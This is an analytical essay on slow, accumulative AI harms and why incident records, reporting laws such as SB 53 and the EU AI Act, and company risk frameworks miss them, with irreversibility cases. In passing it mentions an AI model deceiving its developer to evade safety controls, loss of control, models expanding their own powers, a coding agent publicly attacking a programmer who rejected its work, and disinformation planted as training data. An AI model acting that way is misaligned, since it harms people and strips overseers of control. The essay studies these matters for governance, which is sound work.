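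The loss of skill would become a structural change if hospitals stopped teaching doctors to find adenomas unaided, or scheduled so many patients that nobody could manage without AI. A three-month comparison in four clinics can't show this. A better test is to remove the AI and keep measuring, as the Norwegian researchers did. If detection recovers within weeks, doctors had probably just become less attentive, whereas switching off the AI wouldn't restore a skill that a new generation had never learned. Even then, the change might not be harmful, because hospitals completely reorganised around AI might save more lives.

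### Fabricated sources in professional records

Professional records can deteriorate even if the people who use them keep all their skills. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), the law professor Haber argues that AI errors gain authority as professionals reuse them. For example, a lawyer includes a precedent invented by a chatbot in a court filing, and another lawyer finds it there and cites it too. Each citation makes the precedent look better established, until few people would think to check whether it exists. Haber contrasts this with industrial accidents, in which one failure sets off another. Here nothing visibly breaks, and the error spreads through people doing their jobs as usual. It could spread faster when lawyers use the same model, because the model may invent the same precedent for two of them.

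Haber's most prominent example is a health report that the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published in May 2025. It contained fabricated sources that probably came from AI. Officials at first dismissed the problem as "formatting issues", then released a revised version. The case is good evidence that invented sources can get into an official government document, but weaker evidence of lasting contamination, because journalists exposed the problem that same month. The correction couldn't reach everyone who had saved or quoted the first version, but later readers are likely to recognise such a widely publicised fabrication.

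Similar errors are common in other fields. By 1 March 2026, a database run by Damien Charlotin listed 979 court cases involving AI hallucinations. The journal *PLOS ONE* retracted an article after finding 18 references that it couldn't verify. These are all cases that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many fabrications remain undetected or how often people reuse them. An example from the news site CNET comes closer to showing how errors spread. Its AI-written articles on personal finance contained mathematical errors, and its sister site Bankrate carried some of them too. But this was one company republishing its own work, so it doesn't show errors passing through a series of professionals who each trusted the one before.

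Researchers could test Haber's argument by taking fabricated references that courts and journals have exposed and searching for them in later documents. They would have to leave out documents that mention a fabricated reference only to warn about it. They would also need to compare the fabrications with mistaken references that people made without AI, because scholars were copying one another's citation errors long before chatbots. If AI fabrications spread further or lasted longer than human mistakes, that would be evidence for the ripple effect.

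By itself, the spread of a false reference changes only the record. It harms someone if it alters a ruling or a treatment, or if a client has to pay for the hours a lawyer spends looking for a case that doesn't exist. The change would become structural if judges and doctors could no longer trust any citation without checking it themselves. The extra checks would then burden everyone, including people who had never used AI.

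## Incident records and reporting rules, and what they miss

Charlotin's database of court cases contains only the invented citations that somebody caught. Other public records of AI harm have the same limit, because somebody has to notice an event and describe it before an editor can record it. Reporting laws also rely on events, so under California's AI law, the insurers' underpayments could reach a billion dollars without anyone having to report them.

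### What counts as an incident

By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,200 incidents, as Hoffmann notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). Anyone can submit a news report or other document, and editors decide how to file it. In October 2026 Atherton and McGregor issued a second version of the guide that editors follow, with five questions for each submission:

1. Is there a specific event?
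2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Did harm occur, or nearly occur?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

Most accumulative harm fails the first question. An editor has to know what happened, to whom and in what setting, and "a general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough". A connected series can count as one event, such as a disinformation campaign with the same organisers, tools and targets. But a study that finds a pattern without identifying individual cases counts as an "issue", a category for hazards and concerns. The Polish colonoscopy study would presumably belong there, since the researchers couldn't name a patient whose adenoma a doctor had missed because of AI. Yet the database defines an issue as a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", which doesn't fit harm that researchers have already measured.

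Editors decide whether AI helped cause a harm with a but-for test, which asks whether that specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. AI doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The test works well for a collision, but it can reject every individual case even when AI has increased the total harm. Suppose doctors would miss an adenoma in 100 of 1,000 patients without AI, and their reliance on AI raises the number to 120. AI accounts for 20 of the missed adenomas, but nobody can tell which ones, so there is a one in six chance that AI made the difference for any given patient among the 120. An editor who judged the cases separately would conclude each time that the doctor would probably have missed the adenoma anyway, and would record nothing. If the cases all look alike, they pass the test only when AI more than doubles the rate of harm.

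Editors can link events as "variants" if they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If an editor can't identify the system in one of the events, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer a looser link. An editor would have little reason to connect complaints about two insurers that used differently named derivatives of one model, since few people would know the derivatives were related.

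Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann acknowledges that many harms don't fit an incident database because they "do not materialize in discrete instances". Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy use, students' overreliance on it and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. The database also depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories. Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents harm from systems that work as designed but in the wrong setting.

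### How the records represent harm to workers

Work is a useful test of incident records because AI can affect it through both sudden events, such as a warehouse injury, and slow changes in hiring and pay. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) examined how two trackers represent harm to workers in the United States.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to group news reports into incidents and classify them. Ledford found that it listed 600 US incidents as affecting workers between January 2023 and 1 August 2024, drawn from 6,744 news reports. The monitor labelled 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. In arts and entertainment, the figure was 70%. The 2023 Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage, and Ledford warns that relying on news may overrepresent industries like entertainment. The label "workers" covers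 both people whose jobs AI changes and people who build AI, so readers can learn little about either group from the total.

The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers. Ledford downloaded its 721 incidents, searched the attached news reports for seven terms and judged 57 of the matching incidents to be about labour. No single term worked well. "Scheduling" matched six incidents, all relevant, but missed the other 51. "Compensation" matched 33, but only 11 were relevant. The 57 are probably an undercount, because the search missed any labour incidents whose news reports used none of the seven terms.

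Ledford tested how easily policymakers could find harms already in the trackers. Harms that never reach the news are a separate problem. Suppose ten people leave an office of 100 in a year, and the manager uses AI to avoid replacing two of them. If the office keeps shrinking by 2% a year, 82 people will work there after ten years. Nobody has been dismissed, so journalists have nothing to report and the trackers' editors have no incident to record. An ordinary employment survey would show the decline, though researchers would still have to establish that AI caused it.

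### The legal thresholds

California's SB 53 has the more exact test of the two main laws. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

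- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, is the only trigger that requires no injury or damage.

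The insurers' defect doesn't meet this definition even after customers have lost more than $1 billion, because the loss comes from about five million separate errors. Deleting the word "single" wouldn't change this, because an honest miscalculation isn't theft, and the model has neither helped with a weapon nor evaded anyone's control. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that a specialised claims model might never approach.

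State officials must consider every year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but they are not required to review its definition of "catastrophic risk". From January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of reported incidents, which will cover only incidents that individually met the definition.

The European Union's AI Act has a wider test. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes its definition of a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

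- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes a similar requirement for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

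This definition sets no minimum number of victims and covers indirect causes, so one user's serious illness could qualify. But the provider still has to identify an incident or malfunction that led to it. A power company that gradually loses the staff who could run the grid by hand has had no disruption to report. If the grid later fails and engineers restore it after two weeks, the disruption might be serious but not irreversible. DLA Piper adds that companies have widely criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms vague or undefined.

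### What companies track

Developers decide for themselves which risks to assess before an incident occurs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with SB 53 and with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of systemic risk repeats the Californian figures and the phrase "a single incident", but introduces them with "including", so it can also cover other severe harms.

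The framework has four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the most likely to build up through many small effects, and OpenAI's approach to it is the least developed. The company estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but calls its work on manipulation "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release. This is reasonable for a harm that depends on long use, provided that somebody decides in advance what to look for.

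OpenAI also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, for the dangers it considers most serious. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would track a capability only if its risk was "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this test to three categories of capability. In August 2026, after a security incident and signs that its coming model Astra was unusually good at cyberattacks, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the policy. Its September announcement about the model, *Path to Astra*, still applied the policy and linked to the April 2025 version.

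The last of the five criteria covers some slow harms, because a harm that nobody can repair qualifies however long it takes. But many accumulative harms can be repaired for years before becoming irremediable. An insurer can easily reverse its staff cuts while its former claims handlers are still looking for work, but doing so is much harder once they have retired. To track such a risk in time, OpenAI would have to predict that a repairable harm will become irremediable.

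Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, was narrower. It covered large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that was "directly caused by an AI model" and would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that several models could each stay below such a threshold but exceed it together. If 50 models each contributed $10 billion of damage, the total would be $500 billion, but a company that assessed only its own model would find nothing catastrophic. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but warns against relying on the simulation alone, since its results might not carry over to the real world.

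### Why rules rely on events

A reporting duty has to be clear enough for a company to know when it applies. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can work out when the 15-day reporting period begins if someone has died, but if the law required reports of declining public trust, it couldn't tell when the decline had begun or whether its own model was responsible. California's legislators wrote that they wanted reporting to be "standardized, and objective", and counts of deaths and dollars are closer to that than most measures of social harm.

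Events also make causes easier to prove, because investigators can read the logs, rerun the software and compare what happened with what should have happened. A high threshold keeps the number of reports low enough for officials to read every one. Editors of the AI Incident Database face a similar choice, and Atherton and McGregor tell them not to set the threshold so low that every software defect or inconvenience becomes an incident.

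Researchers have also learned a good deal from incident records. Hoffmann used more than 200 cases to identify six ways AI leads to harm, including misuse, failures of human oversight and attacks on AI systems, and then checked the list against 200 randomly chosen incidents. Many of the cases involved simple systems built for one purpose, so Hoffmann warns against judging danger mainly by how capable a model is. The European Commission expects serious-incident reports to reveal risks early and allow quick action. Replacing incident reports with something broader would lose these benefits.

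### Eight criteria and ten cases

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested how well an event-based system copes with different kinds of harm. They designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules from public health, finance and other fields. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. **Causation:** Did AI help cause the incident?
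2. **Scope:** Do existing rules exclude it, as many do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates without waiting for harm.
4. **Pattern:** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats the group as one case.
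5. **Harm:** Has a recognised kind of harm reached at least level 4, "severe", on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** Does containing it require countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility:** Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrowly avoided harm expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor then chooses one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented cases.

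| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of serious psychological harm | Escalate |
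| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
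| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The procedure worked best on sudden, serious events with an identifiable cause, such as the espionage case. The Grok and psychological cases were harder because no single image or conversation was severe enough to escalate. Gomez and colleagues could not tell whether the harm would have happened without AI when they considered a single chatbot exchange. Both cases qualified only because criterion 4 allowed the assessors to judge many small harms together.

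Ten cases can't show how often such a procedure would fail in practice, and other assessors might have judged them differently, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. The psychological case also relies partly on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. None of the ten cases involved a slow change in an institution, such as doctors losing a skill.

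### From single images to severe harm

At the peak of the Grok case, users were making about 6,700 images an hour, enough to reach a million in a little over six days. Gomez and colleagues think one such image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. The users were not working together, and an assessor who examined each image separately could have reviewed them all without escalating any.

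Grouping the images did not fully solve the problem. Gomez and colleagues also report that, under the scale's written definitions, neither Grok nor the psychological case reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no way to combine categories. Both should therefore have failed criterion 5 as written. They seem to have passed because the assessors judged the total harm to be severe, as regulators' reactions also suggested.

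The procedure therefore needs a way to add up harm both across incidents and across categories. Combining categories is difficult because the levels are only ranks. Nobody has established whether level 3 harms to privacy, dignity and mental health together equal level 4. A rule that added the scores might also escalate many minor cases that touch on several categories.

Grok is also an easy case by the standards of accumulative harm. Unlike the insurers' defect, it involved one company's system and a single feature, and outsiders could count the images it produced. The AI Incident Database has numbered entries for Grok and the psychological case, which shows that its editors can record a pattern once somebody has described it publicly. It has no entry for the insurers' defect.

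### Why cumulative harms go undetected

Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to four features of current rules:

1. Many rules require confirmed harm even when the danger is obvious beforehand, as SB 53 does for leaked weights. By contrast, the World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox.
2. Officials assess incidents one at a time. The EU's AI Act mentions effects that spread "at scale" but gives nobody a method for detecting them.
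3. Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its data whether a system has infringed a fundamental right. SB 53's numbers are clear, but a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below them.
4. Rules designed for events don't work for standing conditions, which have no beginning or end.

The last problem would remain even if regulators lowered every threshold. Chatbots have users in almost every country at all times, so a widespread psychological harm would permanently meet the criteria for cross-border spread. Regulators would have to either escalate it, setting off a constant alarm that people would learn to ignore, or leave a serious harm without a response.

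Better triggers also require agreed categories for scoring harms and collected data to which thresholds can be applied. Developers are usually best placed to see early warning signs, but Gomez and colleagues think developers also have the least incentive to report them. Developers often don't know what happened to users after their conversations, and a hospital that treats those users doesn't have access to the conversations.

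### Grouping incidents by root cause

According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to combine small computer incidents that have the same root cause. The thresholds for a major incident include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours and a financial impact above €100,000. These thresholds are far lower than California's, and a firm can use its own records to check whether it has met them.

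Whether a rule like DORA's would apply to the $200 defect depends on who groups the incidents. Suppose the rule applied once customers had lost $100,000 from one cause. An insurer that settles 2,000 claims a day underpays by an average of $40 a day, so even if it caught every error and grouped them all, it would take nearly seven years to reach the threshold. Across all insurers, the defect costs customers $1 million a day and passes the threshold in less than two and a half hours. The rule would work far better if a regulator could group incidents from different firms.

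The regulator would know only about reported errors. If one affected customer in 100 complained, it would receive 50 relevant complaints a day, worth $10,000, and the total could reach the threshold in ten days. But if customers complained about 1% of all decisions, for whatever reason, those 50 would be among 500,000 complaints a day. To find them, the regulator would need to know which model made each decision and which earlier model it came from. Many insurers couldn't identify the earlier model, because so many derivative models have no recorded parent.

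Grouping also requires a definition of "the same cause". Gomez and colleagues distinguish between technical causes, causes related to a model's capabilities and causes related to the context of its use, and set a different time limit for each. A definition as broad as "the customer dealt with an AI system" would combine unrelated complaints into an apparent disaster. A narrow one, such as "the same version of the same model", would split reports of the insurers' defect among hundreds of derivative models. Firms would also have to share records of their mistakes with a regulator, and perhaps indirectly with competitors, which could expose the firms to lawsuits and compromise their customers' privacy.

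Even a regulator with every developer's data would miss some patterns. In the Russian cases, intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors found the connections, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that records from AI systems would have revealed them.

### Alarms on an abnormal change

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which tracks the rate of a harm and raises an alarm when the rate changes abnormally. Financial firms monitor fraud this way. Some fraud happens every day, so a bank doesn't declare an emergency over each stolen card, but it investigates when losses exceed an agreed level. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

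Gomez and colleagues recommend three steps for AI. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI's estimates of mental health emergencies and Anthropic's estimates of disempowerment potential measure different things. They would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Regulators could set tolerances only after that, for example for a sudden spike or a rise that lasts several months. If regulators skip the first two steps, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

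The choice of baseline can determine whether the alarm ever sounds. Suppose the insurers' error rate grows by 10% with each version, and the alarm sounds when the rate is more than 25% above the baseline. If the regulator keeps the first version as its baseline, the alarm sounds at the third update, when the rate is 33% higher. If it compares each version only with the one before, the alarm never sounds, however high the rate climbs. But a fixed baseline gradually becomes less meaningful as customers and claims change over the years.

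A baseline from before the insurers adopted AI would be better still, because an alarm that responds to change can't detect a defect that was present when the measurements began. But measuring a rare error is expensive. Suppose human claims handlers underpaid 5 customers in 10,000, and the defect raised the rate to 6. Even a regulator that knew the old rate exactly would have to audit about 415,000 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a conventional statistical test. At ten minutes a claim and $50 an hour, the audit would cost about $3.5 million. Customers lose that much to the defect every three and a half days, so the audit would be worthwhile, but the regulator would have to pay for it before knowing whether there was a defect.

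Monitoring many harms also produces false alarms. If regulators checked 20 kinds of harm at ten companies every week, and random variation set off each check 1% of the time, they would investigate about two false alarms a week. A higher threshold for an alarm would reduce this number, but regulators would then take longer to notice a slow increase. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by requiring a report only after something rare and serious has happened.

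### Measuring harm in clinics

Medicine may be the easiest place to try continuous measurement, since hospitals already record what happens to their patients. *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes a measure called P(harm), named after "P(doom)", an informal term for the probability of an AI catastrophe. P(harm) is the estimated probability that a patient whose care involved AI has an adverse outcome of at least a stated severity within a stated time. Independent reviewers examine the cases, and the estimate accounts for how ill the patients were. Each estimate applies to one version of a model in one kind of work, so a hospital can compare an update with the version it replaced.

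A hypothetical hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients to see first. Reviewers examine 20,000 cases and find that 60 patients, or 0.3%, had a serious adverse outcome within 30 days. After an update, they find 90 in another 20,000, or 0.45%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 70 comparisons. If the new patients were no sicker than the old ones, the hospital would have good reason to return to the earlier version while it investigated, even if it couldn't identify any patient the update had harmed.

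The name is somewhat misleading, because P(harm) includes harm that AI didn't cause. Some of the 60 patients would have done badly no matter who assessed them. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker state that the measure can't show what share of the harm AI caused unless researchers add a valid comparison, such as similar patients at a hospital without the system. The reviews would also take a lot of time. At 15 minutes each, the 40,000 cases in the example would take 10,000 hours.

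Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker want hospitals to watch for five problems: disagreement between AI and doctors over complex patients, excessive trust in AI, loss of skills (or failure to learn them), bad advice from consumer chatbots, and faults shared by many hospitals that use the same supplier or underlying model. They describe the existing evidence as early and mixed, and treat each problem as a hypothesis for hospitals to test. Both have business interests in the field. Loaiza-Bonilla, for example, holds equity in two companies and is chief medical AI officer of one.

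They consider shared faults the least developed of the five ideas, and it is also the one a single hospital is least able to test. Suppose a fault in a widely used model causes one additional serious outcome in every 10,000 cases. A hospital with 20,000 cases a year would have about 62 serious outcomes instead of 60, and its staff would reasonably attribute the difference to chance. If 500 hospitals of that size used the model, the fault would seriously harm about 1,000 patients a year, and the hospitals would have to pool their reviews to detect it.

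## Cases that show what makes accumulated change hard to undo

Suppose the 500 hospitals pool their reviews and find the fault in the model they share. Ending its use would prevent about 1,000 serious outcomes a year but would not help the patients it has already harmed. Stopping further harm and restoring what people have lost are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

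It also matters whether undoing a change is impossible or only costly. A hospital can't bring back a patient who has died, but it can retrain doctors who have lost a skill, even if it may decide that it can't afford to. People often use "irreversible" for both. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Gomez and colleagues quote, describes loss of control as a situation where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible".

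### Three tests of irreversibility

Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers, and each has to succeed before the next one can.

| Layer | Question | Time needed to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Can anyone halt the process that causes the harm? | Hours |
| Control | Can the responsible party direct, modify or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks |
| Technical state | Can anyone recover the earlier weights, training data and behaviour? | Weeks to months |
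| Social state | Can society recover what it had before, such as trust in its institutions? | Possibly years |

For each layer, an assessor estimates D, the fraction of the change that nobody can reverse. If a hospital loses 20 specialists and can replace only 15, D is 0.25. While the facts are unclear, the assessor uses the highest value that fits the evidence.

This caution comes from the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that it is worth paying to keep a choice open while you are still learning. In an invented example, a hospital can save $10 million by dismissing the staff who could do the AI's work by hand. There is a one in five chance that the AI will prove unreliable, and rebuilding the team would then cost $50 million. If the hospital dismisses the staff now, it gains nothing on average, because the expected cost of rebuilding is also $10 million. If it first spends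 $2 million to keep them for a year, and dismisses them only if the AI proves reliable, it comes out $6 million ahead on average.

One rule in the procedure is too strict. If the responsible party can never regain control, Gomez and colleagues set D to 1 for the technical and social layers as well. In the insurance example, the developer has permanently lost control of the derivative models, so the rule would class the customers' losses as completely irreversible. But the insurers could refund those customers in a few months if they had the records.

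Gomez and colleagues are more flexible when full recovery is possible but unaffordable. They borrow the idea of a "target state" from environmental clean-up, where regulators may let some contamination remain on an old factory site, depending on its future use. D then measures the harm left at the agreed target. The people who agree on the target may not be those who live with that harm, especially if it crosses a border.

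*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes a different test, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. The paper calls a harm effectively irreversible if nobody can restore "functional equivalence" within a period that matters for governance. The restored institution must work as well as the old one but doesn't have to be identical to it. A harm crosses the Baseline if it is effectively irreversible, alters trust or reputations across many decisions, and spreads faster than anyone can correct it.

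The response depends on the kind of harm. Ordinary remedies such as refunds cover repairable harm. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it wasn't careless, covers irreversible harm to a few people. Harm that crosses the Baseline requires precautions in the system's design, such as showing where content came from. Duseja leaves job losses from AI that works as intended to economic policy.

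Under this test, ordinary remedies would still be enough for the insurers' underpayments even at $1 billion, which seems right. But the result depends heavily on the period someone chooses. If a hospital needs five years to rebuild a skill, the loss is reversible for a government that plans ten years ahead, but not for a patient who arrives during an outage next month.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply the idea to decisions instead of harms. A decision counts as irreversible if reversing it would have a large expected cost, whether physical, legal, financial or political. They propose three limits:

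- AI systems should have no authority to carry out irreversible decisions.
- AI systems should not directly control critical resources, such as weapons or large computing clusters.
- AI systems should not expand their own powers, beyond a small fixed rate, without outside approval.

They argue in part that rare errors add up. If each action has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in 10 million and there are 50 million actions a day, that chance is more than 99% each day.

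They also offer a theorem that the three limits keep ultimate control with people. The proof has a gap, because authority that grows at even a small fixed rate eventually passes any upper bound. For accumulative harm, a more serious problem is that the limit on irreversible decisions applies to each decision separately. Any one underpayment of $200 is cheap to reverse, so a model could make every such underpayment while obeying all three limits.

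Under all three tests, a change counts as irreversible if it can be reversed but doing so would be too expensive or too slow, and all three support taking precautions before the harm is certain. A company could apply Shu and Wei's limits now by restricting what its software is permitted to do, although they haven't calibrated their model on data. The four layers are the most useful for an existing problem because an assessor can answer the questions about containment and control fairly quickly, though no test can give a quick answer about society.

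Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, and that anyone who calls it permanent has to explain what rules out the remaining ways to recover. They also note that successful prevention can make the remaining cases look worse. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful changes a year are irreversible, and a new safeguard prevents 60 of the reversible ones and five of the irreversible ones. The irreversible share rises from 20% to 43%, although both kinds of harm become less common.

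Five features make reversal harder in practice: nobody can recall the copies, descendants keep a trait, nobody can stop every copy, users have adapted, and people have lost the skills or records needed to go back.

### Copies beyond recall

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, which they had fine-tuned from a model by the French company Mistral. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, the researchers deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people who had already downloaded it uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which ran models for customers, had put the model into service almost as soon as it came out, as the company describes in *Toxicity Test Results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

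Microsoft's recall failed and the release could not be undone, but this doesn't show that the model harmed anyone. Microsoft regretted the release because it had omitted a test. That omission was easy to repair, since anyone with a copy could still run the test, as OctoAI did.

A warning can make recall even harder. In May 2025 Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models made to depict real people, and gave uploaders short notice before removing the files. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models first. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded the collection to Hugging Face and that hundreds of members were still looking for models Civitai had removed.

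Complete recall is unrealistic even if nearly everyone cooperates. If 1,000 people have downloaded a model and each has a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, one surviving copy may be enough to cause a disaster. Accumulated harm, however, usually depends on how much people use a system, so if 99% of users gave up a model that underpays customers, customers would lose about 99% less, even though the model still existed.

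### Descendants that keep the trait

In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identified hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that created the dataset, took it offline, then published a cleaned version in August 2024.

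The cleaned dataset helps developers who train new models, but it can't change a model already trained on the old one. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researcher David Thiel had urged developers to delete or clean training sets built from LAION-5B, and platforms to stop offering an older version of the Stable Diffusion model.

That version stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months, until the company Runway removed it in the same week that LAION published the cleaned data. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of its derivatives, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, so cleaning the data and removing the model from Hugging Face had not affected those copies.

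Even retraining might not have removed the dangerous ability. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* quotes the Stanford paper's caution that the abuse images did not necessarily have a drastic influence on the models' output, though the paper considers some influence likely. A model that has learned about sexual activity and about children from separate, legal images may be able to combine the two. To remove the ability from a derivative, its owner would therefore need to know both which model it came from and which part of the training had caused the ability.

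Other owners want to keep a trait or bring it back. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the platform had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and many of those remained.

### When nobody can stop every copy

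Sienicki and Sienicki argue that distribution alone doesn't make a system uncontrollable. In their view, to stop a system, people need to be able to find the harmful process, observe what it does and interrupt its parts. Someone also needs the authority to act, and essential services need a fallback that doesn't share the fault. Extra copies can keep a service running during a repair, but any with the same defect must also be shut down.

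The WannaCry worm of 2017 had spread to computers around the world when a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, and the copies that could reach it stopped spreading. Modified versions with a different address appeared within days, and another researcher registered that one. Hutchins had no authority over the infected computers, but he could stop much of the further harm because the copies shared a weakness. He couldn't unlock the files that the worm had already encrypted.

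AI models have no such switch by default, but companies that run them for others can provide something similar. OctoAI offered WizardLM-2 under the general name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep switching to the best available variant. Customers might not have known which model they were using, but OctoAI could have replaced it for all of them at once. Payment companies had no control over any model on Civitai, yet their pressure led the site to change its content rules, and users then moved the banned models to another platform.

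The Russian disinformation case that Gomez and colleagues assessed is harder to undo. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites, and its predecessors have published about 3.6 million articles a year, and AI developers have collected some of this text as training data. In one audit, ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Developers can block the sites, but the network can create new ones, and nobody controls the training data of every developer.

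Gomez and colleagues consider the damage to the models effectively irreversible because developers across the industry would have to retrain them. The obstacle is cost and coordination, though, and developers train new models regularly anyway. If they filtered out the known sites each time, much of the effect might disappear as people moved to newer models. Developers would have to keep updating the filter, and readers who already believed the claims might not change their minds.

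### Users and institutions that have adapted

OpenAI had full control over GPT-4o in ChatGPT and still found it hard to withdraw. On 7 August 2025, it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose. Many users protested, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day by then, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. The share was small partly because people without a subscription couldn't choose GPT-4o. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, 0.1% would still be 800,000 people.

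Withdrawing the model was technically simple both times, and users' attachment made it harder but not impossible. The six months between the two attempts gave people time to try alternatives. But retiring a model doesn't by itself help people who had come to depend on it. Some may have lost a source of comfort, and others may have carried the same habits over to its successor.

Shu and Wei describe how organisations adapt to an AI system by redesigning their screens around its output, reducing staff and no longer practising the procedures for unusual cases. In their model, the advantage of keeping the system grows each period in proportion to its share of the work. Removing the system therefore becomes harder even if it never changes.

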